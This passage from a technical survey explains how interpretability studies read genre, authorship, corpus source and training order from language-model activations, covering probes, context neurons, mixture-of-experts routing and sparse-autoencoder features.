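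Probe accuracy may not rise through the layers in every model. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell idiomatic sentences ("bite the bullet") from conventional ones ("the dog is outside"). In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent in the later layers. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input, at 85 per cent, and fell to about chance by the final layer.

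These percentages come from only 40 sentences, so 97.5 per cent means 39 correct. At each layer, the probes used just 15 of the more than a thousand dimensions, picked because the activations varied strongly along them. The fall in Gemma could mean the information moved to other dimensions. A study of novels supports this explanation, because its probes worked better in the deeper layers of the same Gemma model.

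### Telling novels apart from a single token

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels from Project Gutenberg into excerpts of 8 to 128 tokens. The cuts ignored sentence boundaries, and an excerpt could even end in the middle of a word. The researchers fed the excerpts to base models and trained probes on only the last token's activations.

Using the last token avoids much of the trouble with averages. An average includes every word of the passage directly, but information about earlier words can reach the last token only through attention.

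The main comparison used a linear probe on Llama-3.2-1B to distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. The probe could barely separate the two books with very short excerpts or in the first few layers, but its accuracy rose above 90 per cent with longer excerpts and in deeper layers. Three other base models of similar size, including Gemma-3-1B, showed the same pattern. The gain from longer excerpts fits the idea that a model accumulates evidence about a text's origin token by token.

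In a harder test, the researchers used thirteen books, all but one in English, and a small neural network as the probe. It identified the right book for 75 per cent of 128-token excerpts, where guessing would give 8 per cent. Most of its errors were between books by the same author. It confused Woolf's two novels with each other at a rate of 44.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between them, but the rate was only 2.1 per cent between her novels and other authors' books. If the probe had relied mainly on characters' names, Woolf's two novels would have been as easy to separate as any other pair. Books by one author can still differ a great deal, as the rate was only 6.6 per cent for Herman Melville's *Moby Dick* and *Pierre*, perhaps because *Moby Dick* is about whaling and *Pierre* is not.

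The last token seems to carry mostly information about vocabulary. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens of every excerpt, a linear probe still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97 per cent accuracy, so separating the two novels did not require word order. The last token does carry some information about word order, since the researchers could perfectly separate excerpts shuffled in small blocks from excerpts shuffled in large ones.

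Vocabulary could reflect an author's style or just the subject of the book. In a test of this, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, wrote fiction in a nineteenth-century manner on the same six topics, such as sailing and marriage. Linear probes on Llama's activations could identify which of the two had written an excerpt. Because the topics were the same, topic alone doesn't explain the result.

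In another experiment, a probe trained to separate Flaubert from Hugo in French was 79 per cent accurate, and it reached 82 per cent on English translations of the same two novels. On pairs that included Zola, its accuracy was only 63 to 65 per cent. The probe clearly wasn't relying on particular French words. But content explains the transfer to English at least as well as style does, because a translation keeps the plot, setting and subject and often loses the style.

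All thirteen books are long prose works, and most are novels, so the study provides little evidence about genre. Its labels are individual books, which makes it a very small study of source. The test excerpts came from the same books as the training excerpts, so a probe that recognises passages from *Mrs Dalloway* may not recognise Woolf's writing in other books.

### Authors and genres in unseen novels

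To close that gap, a researcher can test on whole novels that were absent from training. Hicke and Mimno (2025) did this for authorship and genre in *Looking for the inner music*, using single sentences of 20 to 50 words. Their authorship set has 81 novels by 27 authors, and their genre set has 30 novels across fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. They withheld one novel per author and one per genre from training.

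In their main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned language models to write out the name of a sentence's author or genre. Fine-tuning changes a model, so success doesn't show that the information was there beforehand. The best models attributed over 50 per cent of all test sentences to the right author and over 70 per cent to the right genre. On sentences from novels withheld from training, their accuracy was about 6.5 times chance for authors and 2.5 times chance for genres, or roughly 24 and 50 per cent. Much of what the models had learned was therefore specific to the novels in the training set. Testing a genre probe only on books it was trained on would likewise overstate how well it recognises genre.

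Hicke and Mimno also tested two models before fine-tuning them, which better shows what models learn from ordinary training. Given a sentence and a list of the five genres, Llama-3-8B chose correctly 57 per cent of the time and Google's Flan-T5-XL 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Llama may have memorised the books, since it also identified the author for 42 per cent of these sentences. Flan-T5-XL identified the author for only four sentences, so its result is better evidence that a model can recognise genre from the writing.

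The researchers then changed the test sentences to find out which properties mattered. Removing punctuation and capital letters slightly reduced accuracy for authors but hardly affected accuracy for genres. Masking proper nouns had a fairly small effect on both. Shuffling the words reduced accuracy far more, leaving Flan-T5-XL less accurate than a simple classifier based on word counts.

Shuffling made almost no difference in the Eliot and Woolf experiment, perhaps because the classifiers were trained differently. Sarfati and colleagues apparently fitted their probes to shuffled excerpts, so the probes could learn to use whatever vocabulary cues remained. Hicke and Mimno trained their models on normal sentences and tested them on scrambled ones, which the models had not learned to handle. Identifying one of 27 authors from a single sentence may also require finer cues than telling apart two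 very different novelists.

Hicke and Mimno conclude, partly from activations, that authorial style is easier to characterize than genre, although it may be harder to detect. Before fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL, they averaged the model's activations for each word across a given author's uses of it, and compared this average with the word's average across all authors. The fine-tuned model was more accurate on authors whose use of words was unusual (a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to the norm) and on authors whose usage was consistent from the training sentences to the test sentences (0.66). They found no significant correlation of either kind for genres.

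They suggest this is because many authors contribute to a genre, each with their own habits, so little word-level usage is common to all of them. That is plausible, but the correlations for authors rest on 27 data points and those for genres on only five, so a correlation for genres would have to be extremely strong to reach statistical significance. The genre results on unseen novels also depend on a single withheld book per genre. The books date from 1726 to 2003, so a model can sometimes get the genre right by recognising the period. The study gives good evidence that word usage reflects the author, but only weak evidence that it doesn't reflect the genre.

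### Easy and hard distinctions

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report only averages over categories, but with an average F1 of 0.98 over five categories, no category can have scored below about 0.9, even if the other four were perfect. Code is therefore easy to tell from prose, at least in model-written text, and the other four categories are easy to identify too. But code is full of braces, semicolons and indentation, which a word count also picks up, so a high score on code is very weak evidence that the model represents document type.

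Verse is also easy to identify, at least in English. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than Words*, fine-tuned four small language models on single sentences from Project Gutenberg. In English, their BERT model separated poetry from novels with an F1 of 0.97 for both classes. When it separated novels from drama, its F1 was 0.90 for novels and 0.67 for drama. Because the study fine-tuned its models, these figures show how distinct the genres are, not what the activations of a model trained only to predict text contain.

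It is also fairly easy to read from a model's activations how narrative a passage is. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in three language models that were more active on more narrative passages, in a collection covering 18 genres. Switching these neurons and features off harmed the models' predictions of narrative text more than their predictions of other text, which is evidence that the models use them. Within single genres, their activity was much less closely related to how narrative a passage was, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.21 among fables. Some of the signal may therefore reflect differences between genres rather than narrative as such.

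Web registers are harder to classify. The average score of 0.71 over eight categories could come from seven scores of about 0.8 and one close to zero. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also mapped both datasets in two dimensions with a separate embedding model. The five categories of model-written text formed fairly distinct clusters, while the CORE categories overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

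People struggle with these categories too. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, report that at least three of the four coders agreed on only 69 per cent of the English CORE texts. Their classifiers, trained specifically to identify 25 registers, reached an F1 of at most about 0.80. The score rose above 0.90 when they removed documents with uncertain labels, and they conclude that ambiguity in web registers limits the score more than weak classifiers do. The comparison with 0.71 is rough, because their F1 pools all decisions, which gives common registers more weight than a macro F1 does, and because their documents could have several labels. Still, it suggests that 0.71 may not be far below what the labels allow.

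Opinion, for example, is hard to separate from informational text. In the CORE scheme, a review of a phone is opinion, a neutral description of it is informational description, and a description meant to sell it is informational persuasion. All three can mention the screen, the battery and the price. They differ in whether the writer is judging, describing or selling, which may show in only a few phrases, and many real pages do two of these at once. Henriksson and colleagues report that pages combining registers make up as much as a quarter of the web, which limits how well any probe can score when each page has a single label.

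Some of the boundaries are also matters of convention. The scheme puts opinion blogs under opinion but editorials under informational persuasion. Separating the two may not help a language model predict text, since they may continue in much the same way. If a probe confuses them, the model may still represent register well but divide it differently. On the easy categories, a probe's success may not show that the model represents register, because the probe can succeed by counting words. A more informative test would use texts that share vocabulary and subject but differ in type, as experiments described in a later section try to do.

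## Neurons that mark the corpus a text came from

The probes in the previous section could combine every entry of an activation, and they mostly predicted genre, register or a particular book. Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for single neurons that indicate which part of the Pile a passage came from or which language it is in. They found neurons in the Pythia models that are active on US patents, on French or on Go code, and nearly inactive on other text.

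### Probes limited to k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that gives a non-zero weight to at most k neurons. When k is 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. A full linear probe can add up thousands of weak cues from the wording, whereas a one-neuron probe works well only if one neuron already carries the information.

Gurnee and colleagues applied these probes to the neurons inside the MLPs, not to the residual stream. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its computation depends on which neuron carries which information. No such function acts on the residual stream, and a model could work equally well with the entries of that stream mixed together by a rotation, so there is little reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful.

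The hard part is choosing the neurons. A layer of the largest model they studied, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 16,384 of them, which makes about 134 million possible pairs and more than $10^{29}$ possible sets of eight. The simplest method scores each neuron separately, by how much its average activation differs between passages with the label (the set $P$) and passages without it (the set $N$):

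$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on passage $i$. A neuron that averages 1.9 on patents and 0.1 on everything else scores 1.8. The researcher keeps the k neurons with the highest scores and fits an ordinary linear probe to those alone.

This method can pick two neurons that carry the same information, since it evaluates each neuron separately. One alternative is to fit a probe to many neurons with a penalty on large weights, then keep the neurons with the largest weights. Another is to search for the best set with an exact optimisation algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods across all their models and more than 100 properties, from parts of speech to people's occupations.

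| How the neurons were chosen | Average F1, k = 1 | Average F1, k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a penalised probe | 0.82 | 0.91 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53.0 |

The simplest method does about as well as the exact search in a tiny fraction of the time, although the exact search covered only 50 promising neurons per layer and often hit its one-minute limit. Eight neurons picked at random reach 0.76 (first row), so a good score from a handful of neurons doesn't show that those neurons have a special role.

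### Patents, Go and French

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. To probe for a text's source, they used nine of the Pile's 22 subsets: GitHub, PubMed Abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, FreeLaw, HackerNews, arXiv papers, Enron emails, and USPTO patent backgrounds. They took 8,413 passages of 512 tokens, each starting at a random point in its document, so the probes could rarely rely on a title or a standard opening.

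These nine subsets are fairly distinctive. The list leaves out Books3 and Pile-CC, which each contain many kinds of text, and includes only one of the Pile's two large biomedical collections. Separating patents from Wikipedia and emails is easier for a neuron than separating two samples of the general web.

Two more sets of labels covered nine programming languages in GitHub files and nine natural languages in European Parliament proceedings. The paper plots the best single neuron's F1 for each subset and language but does not give the values. It reports that accuracy among the programming languages was lowest for HTML and XML, probably because those files contain a lot of plain text.

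The probes used activations averaged over each passage, so they couldn't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns. The researchers therefore also recorded the best neurons' activations on every token. Some neurons were active on most tokens in one context and on almost none outside it. The researchers call these context neurons and found most of them in the middle layers.

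Many programming languages use the keyword "return", and it is the same token in all of them. The Go neuron, in layer 6 (counting from zero) of the 1-billion-parameter model, is active on "return" in Go code but not in other languages. This suggests that such neurons let later layers treat the same token differently depending on where the text came from, which helps with "return" because what typically follows it differs between languages. The neurons for French and for patents showed the same pattern, with the largest differences on particular tokens that also occur in other text.

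Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a network devotes a whole neuron to one context to avoid interference. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in the smallest of the seven models, for example, is active on a long list of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". Sharing a neuron causes little interference when two phrases never occur at the same token. But a context like French lasts for a whole passage and occurs together with many other properties, so sharing would cause constant interference.

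The exceptions suggest that these neurons respond to the wording near a token, not to where the document came from. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, the notes that programmers write in ordinary language, even though the comments come from GitHub too. The French neuron is active on French names in text that isn't French. So "source neuron" is a misleading name, even though the neurons' average activation over a passage predicts its source well.

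A neuron can also look more specific than it is. When the researchers searched for neurons that mark the titles of scientific papers, they found one with an F1 above 0.95. But on a larger sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The negative examples in the test set included so few headings that the error barely affected the score. The patent neuron could likewise be active on some rare kind of technical or legal text outside the nine subsets.

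### What switching off one neuron does

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron at zero on every token and measured the loss. Predictions became clearly worse in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. The increase in loss within the context is the main evidence that later layers use the neuron. The small change elsewhere is less informative, because if a neuron is already near zero on English text, setting it to zero has little effect there.

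The increase in loss depended heavily on model size. Switching off one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't specify the kind of text used for the second figure. The context neurons it shows from the largest model mark Pile subsets, not languages, so the two figures may not be comparable.

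An 8 per cent increase is large for one neuron out of 12,288. If the loss was 3 nats per token, it rose by 0.24, which means that the model gave the correct next token about a fifth less probability than before. For the larger model, a loss of 2 nats would have risen by 0.004, and the probability of the correct token would have fallen by less than half a per cent. (The starting losses of 3 and 2 are only for illustration.)

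The ablation measures how much a model depends on one neuron, not on the information that the neuron carries, so it can't show that larger models rely less on what kind of text they are processing. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and several of them may carry much the same information. Some may also be more specialised. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and people shouting on the internet. If a large model has split "French" in this way, removing one neuron would have little effect, even if the model relies on recognising French as much as a small model does.

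A sparse probe can also miss redundant neurons, because it needs only one of them to classify well. To measure how much a large model depends on the source of a text, one would have to switch off every neuron that carries that information, or remove that information from the residual stream altogether, which a later section describes. The 0.2 per cent does show that, in a model of this size, switching off the single best neuron for a context gives little control over predictions about that context.

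### Do experts specialise by source?

The Pythia models are dense, meaning that every neuron takes part in processing every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has a set of separate MLPs, called experts, and a small component called the router. For each token, the router multiplies the activation by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the few experts with the highest scores process the token. If tokens from patents always went to the same experts, the router's choices would be a record of the source, and the model would use this record by design.

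The developers of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts per layer, looked for this in several Pile subsets and found little variation between them. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets. For each expert $E$ and subset $u$, they computed

$$\frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)},$$

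the subset's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, this equals $p(E \mid u)/p(E)$. The model picks 4 of 32 experts for each token, so an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If every patent token went to one such expert, the ratio for that expert and patents would be 8. If routing ignored the source, it would be 1.

In early, middle and late layers, the ratios were tightly concentrated around 1. The router chose a few experts much more often for GitHub or arXiv papers, but there was nothing close to a dedicated expert for each subset. The router's choices could still contain information about the source, because small differences could add up over many tokens and layers. The study did not test whether the whole pattern of choices identifies the subset.

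Each expert handles many narrow and mostly unrelated things. For each one, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would pick it and grouped them by meaning. In a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, where a true domain specialist would have one and a random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert, for example, covered both instructions to a C compiler and herbs and spices.

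During training, a load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. If each batch contains only a few documents, the router can do this only by spreading each document's tokens over many experts. The absence of source experts may therefore reflect this penalty more than a lack of source information in the activations.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the router in a mixture-of-experts model is a linear map, so it sends tokens with similar activations to similar experts. They conclude that specialisation is a property of the model's representations, not of the routing mechanism. They also found that the resulting patterns are hard for people to interpret.

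Even so, individual experts can look like specialists. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes an expert in the fourth layer of OLMoE, a small open model, that operates mostly on legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "patents" and "inventor". It resembles Gurnee and colleagues' patent neuron, but it is an entire expert. However, a language model wrote the description from the 20 passages on which the expert had the largest effect, and these may not show what else the expert does. In Herbst and colleagues' tests, most such descriptions predicted an expert's activity with an F1 above 0.8. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE with a stricter test and many more negative examples, the average F1 was 0.31. The label "patent and legal expert" is best treated as a description of the passages on which the expert has the largest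 effect.

Herbst and colleagues also ran sparse probes on 12 models and found that single neurons inside experts matched concepts much more cleanly than single neurons in dense models. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the researchers kept the best result for each concept over all layers and, in the mixture-of-experts models, over all experts. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so it had 1,024 chances to produce a good neuron, while a dense model had one per layer. The probes for each expert also used only the tokens that the router had sent to it, so those tokens had already been filtered.

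A change in training can produce experts that specialise by kind of document. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 128 experts per layer on a trillion tokens. During training, the router had to send all of a document's tokens to experts from a limited pool, which it selected by averaging its scores over the whole document. They also applied the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, so that it no longer spread a single document's tokens across the experts. The model received no labels for the documents' topics or sources.

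They then grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts the router favoured. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the groups were word classes, such as prepositions and definite articles. In EMO, the groups included news reporting, health, US politics, and reviews of films, music and books. Most tokens of a document fell into the same group. Some of these groups are kinds of document and others are topics, so the experiment doesn't separate the two.

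The grouping also let EMO work well with fewer experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, EMO's accuracy on exam questions in that subject fell by about one percentage point, while the ordinary model's fell by about ten. With all experts available, EMO performed about as well as the ordinary model overall, though slightly worse on several benchmarks. So a network can organise its computation by kind of document with little loss of performance, but ordinary training doesn't produce this organisation at the level of whole experts.

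### Fingerprints of filtered web corpora

People can easily recognise patents and Go code, but they may not notice which web corpus a text came from. Much of the training data for recent models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers have filtered in different ways to make corpora such as C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. All three contain ordinary web pages on every subject. If a text still shows which of them it came from, a model could learn to recognise its source.

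Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters to identify which of the three corpora a single text came from. It was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. On C4 against FineWeb alone, it reached 88 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples. The same kind of classifier reached 98.25 per cent on six more distinct sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

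To find out what gives a corpus away, they changed the texts and trained new classifiers to separate C4 from FineWeb.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, keeping format and structure | 83.2 |
| Rewritten, with no instruction about format | 79.5 |
| Rewritten, with as little formatting as possible | 66.0 |
| Original wording, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4 |
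| Word counts only | 63.5 |

Formatting clearly matters, since removing it lowers the score by 15 points, while rewriting every sentence lowers it by only 4. But no single property accounts for the whole difference, and topic also contributes. For example, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb contain more advertising than more heavily filtered corpora.

These differences affect prediction. Mansour and Heckel trained one small model on C4 and another on FineWeb, then compared their perplexity, a measure derived from the loss (lower is better). On new C4 text, the C4 model scored 30.5 and the FineWeb model 34.2, a gap of about 0.11 nats per token. On new FineWeb text, the C4 model scored 39.2 and the FineWeb model 34.4, a gap of about 0.13 nats per token. A model trained on both corpora could therefore predict text better by distinguishing between them, even though the categories mean nothing to a reader.

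Models also reproduce these fingerprints in the text they write. Three base models, each trained on a different filtered corpus, generated texts starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora assigned 89.2 per cent of these texts to the right corpus, almost the same as its accuracy on the originals. The models don't need to represent the source in their activations to produce this result, because a model trained on one corpus can reproduce its patterns without distinguishing it from other corpora.

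Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each of two models trained on known mixtures of sources, such as books, code, Wikipedia and web pages, and classified the texts by source. The share of texts from each source roughly matched the training mixture, apart from some confusion between C4 and the rest of Common Crawl. The mixture formula predicts this result for a model that starts with almost no context, because the posterior over sources is then close to the prior. The experiment measured only the generated text and did not look for neurons or directions that encode the source.

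### Traces of training order

A corpus fingerprint is a property of the text, so anyone with a good enough classifier can find it without access to the model. Activations can also contain traces of how the model was trained. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by random strings such as "sjdhf". The datasets had the same style and kind of content, and differed only in which people they covered and when the model trained on them.

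The researchers then asked new questions about these people and averaged the activations for each dataset. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, or about 80 per cent when the aliases were ordinary words such as "prickly cyan mouse". The probe was tested only on people it had not been trained on. On a model without the fine-tuning, accuracy was 50 per cent, so the names alone did not reveal the dataset.

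The direction mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a dataset. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier dataset, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end of the line. More training on a dataset also moved its average that way, so the direction doesn't reflect recency alone. After 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, but the averages kept their original order.

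All these experiments used fine-tuning on models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether ordinary pretraining leaves similar traces. If it does, they could confound studies of source, because developers sometimes add particular collections late in training. A probe that separates such a collection from the rest could be detecting how recently the model was trained on it rather than anything about the text.

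### Resemblance and membership

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that the direction from people the model had never trained on to people it had trained on put the six datasets in the right order. This comes close to membership inference, which is determining whether a particular text was in the training data. Membership inference is easy to confuse with identifying a text's source. A patent filed next year will resemble the patents in the Pile, so the patent neuron should be active on it, even though no existing model has trained on it.

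Gurnee and colleagues' experiments show that context neurons can respond to a kind of text even when the model hasn't seen the individual document. They took their passages from the Pile's test set, which the Pile's creators had set aside from the training data, so the Pythia models had never trained on these texts, apart from any duplicates. The researchers suggest that such neurons could help a model detect whether an input comes from its training distribution, which would still mean identifying the kind of text rather than the individual document.

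Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, trained probes to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They gathered texts the model had never trained on, fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half, and trained a linear probe on the copy's activations to separate the two halves. They then applied the probe to the original model's activations on texts that might have been in its pretraining data. The random split is a good design because the two halves don't differ in source, style or date, so the probe has to use whatever the fine-tuning changed.

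The probe did better than methods based on the model's loss on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks are less carefully designed than the probe's training. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, the texts from the training data are abstracts of older papers in computer science and mathematics, and the other texts are abstracts from 2024 onwards. The newer abstracts may mention methods and models that didn't exist when the model was trained. The model's activations on them could therefore look unfamiliar even if it had never trained on the older abstracts either. The researchers also used part of each benchmark to choose the layer for the probe, which could favour a layer sensitive to date.

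The Pile allows a cleaner comparison because its training and test sets contain the same 22 subsets from the same period. A probe that detects a text's source should work equally well on both sets, while one that detects whether a text was in the training set should distinguish training patents from test patents.

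## Sparse-autoencoder features for kinds of document

Neurons like the ones for patents and Go code are unusual. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a more typical neuron in a small language model, which was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That neuron would be a poor detector of academic prose, even if the model represents academic prose well elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that runs across many neurons.

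A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without labels. This helps in studying document type because a probe can only test for categories a researcher has already thought of, and a model may divide texts differently.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the activation $h$ at one token into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and the decoder uses these strengths to build an approximation of $h$:

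$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$, and $z_j$ gives its strength at this token. An SAE has many more features than $h$ has entries. For example, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, trained on the 4,096-entry activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

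An SAE has so many directions that it could rebuild the same activation in endless ways, and sparsity narrows the options. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total strength of their features, and others keep only the strongest few features at each token (50 in Llama Scope).

The statute token from the toy example is $h = (2,\ 5,\ 1)$. Suppose the SAE has learned the directions $(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ and $(0.8,\ 0,\ -0.6)$, among others. Strengths of 2, 5 and 1 rebuild the token exactly. If only two of these three features can be active, the best choice is the first two, which give $(1.2,\ 5,\ 1.6)$ with a squared error of 1.

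Researchers usually switch a feature off by subtracting $z_j d_j$ from the activation. This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, which can affect the model's predictions. When He and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 15 of Llama with the SAE's approximations, the model's loss rose by 0.162. That is slightly more than the difference in loss between small models trained on the matching web corpus and those trained on the wrong one, so an SAE could in principle miss information as subtle as a corpus fingerprint.

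Features don't come with names, so He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages on which a feature was strongest and asked it for a description. People who checked a sample of features found no clear pattern in about 10 per cent of them. Like the descriptions of experts, these labels rest on the strongest examples and may miss what a feature does at lower strengths, as He and colleagues acknowledge. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairer way to write labels, using ten random passages where the feature is active and ten where it isn't.

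If the category is known in advance, an SAE is usually the wrong tool. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the activations directly. This is unsurprising because the encoder can lose information about a token but can't add any. Peng and colleagues argue that the advantage of SAEs is in discovering concepts nobody specified beforehand.

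### Features for court cases, patents and medical papers

Features for kinds of text appeared in the earliest sparse-autoencoder work on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic reports that they extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. Peng and colleagues mention a feature for citations in scientific papers among the findings of this period. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

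Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) give more recent examples in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares features from three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They trained two of the SAEs, both on layer 12. The third is available on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their labels.

| Kind of text | Standard SAE | Neuronpedia SAE | Sequence-consistent SAE (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
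| Court opinions | 1482: court case names | 1042: court case citations | 1293: court case citations |
| Patents | 1989: patent descriptions and technical terms | 16211: information related to patents and inventions | 2920: patent descriptions |
| Medical papers | 205: medical research studies | 1900: terms related to medical treatment and procedures | 1167: medical case reports |

The numbers only identify features within each SAE. The agreement across rows is less impressive than it looks, because Bhalla and colleagues searched for matching features. Most of the labels name something that occurs in a kind of document, not the kind of document itself. For example, court opinions are full of case citations, but so are law textbooks, and newspaper articles may contain them too. "Patent descriptions" and "medical case reports" come closest to naming document types.

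Bhalla and colleagues also strengthened individual features while Gemma continued the words "We find". With the medical feature of the sequence-consistent SAE, the model wrote about a rare case of a 40-year-old man with kidney failure. The feature may have changed mainly the topic, since "We find" already suggests a research paper, and the model wrote a physics abstract with the standard SAE's medical feature at the lowest strength shown. A feature for book titles and authors gives better evidence of a change of genre, because with it the model continued the same opening as promotional copy for a book on leadership.

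Labels that name a register need similar caution. In a dataset of paired chatbot responses, a sequence-consistent SAE feature labelled "legal and formal language" was more active on the responses that human raters rejected than on those they preferred. None of the example responses that Bhalla and colleagues print is a legal document. One is a long answer about immigration that quotes a journalist. The researchers attribute the pattern to rejected responses being longer and containing more quotations. They also found features labelled "programming concepts" and "informal personal anecdotes" in the same dataset, and these labels could be equally loose guides to code and forum posts.

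The document types an SAE has features for also depend on its training data. The mix used by He and colleagues includes GitHub, books, arXiv papers and Stack Exchange. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection for the Qwen3 assistant models, trained only on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. An SAE trained on few forum threads is less likely to learn a feature for them. Even SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so the absence of a forum feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent forums.

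### Describing whole documents

An SAE gives each token its own feature strengths, so to describe a whole document, Jiang and colleagues took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. They used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE at layer 50 with 65,536 features. Taking the maximum means that a single "Dear Sir" counts in full, whereas an average would dilute it. It also means that a novel that quotes one paragraph of a statute can score as high for legal language as the statute itself.

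Researchers can then compare two datasets by the share of documents in which each feature appears. Jiang and colleagues tested this on film descriptions with known genres and on chatbot answers written in known tones. GPT-5 compared the five most distinctive features with the true difference, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The averages were 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. However, film genre differs from document type, since descriptions of a thriller and a romance are the same kind of document. Tone is closer to register, but some matches were indirect. For an "organised" tone, one of the top features was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

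Another test used 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Jiang and colleagues grouped the paragraphs using only the features whose labels matched one of these properties. The groups fitted each property better than groups based on ordinary text embeddings, which mostly reflected topic. The automatic groups of web pages in the first section also matched topic much better than format. Information about style can be present in a model's activations but hard to find if topic dominates the comparison.

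SAE features can also separate what a text is from what it is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts showing a "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about such a malfunction, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Identifying document type requires the same distinction, for example between a patent and an article about patent law.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that occur in the same documents. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

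$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

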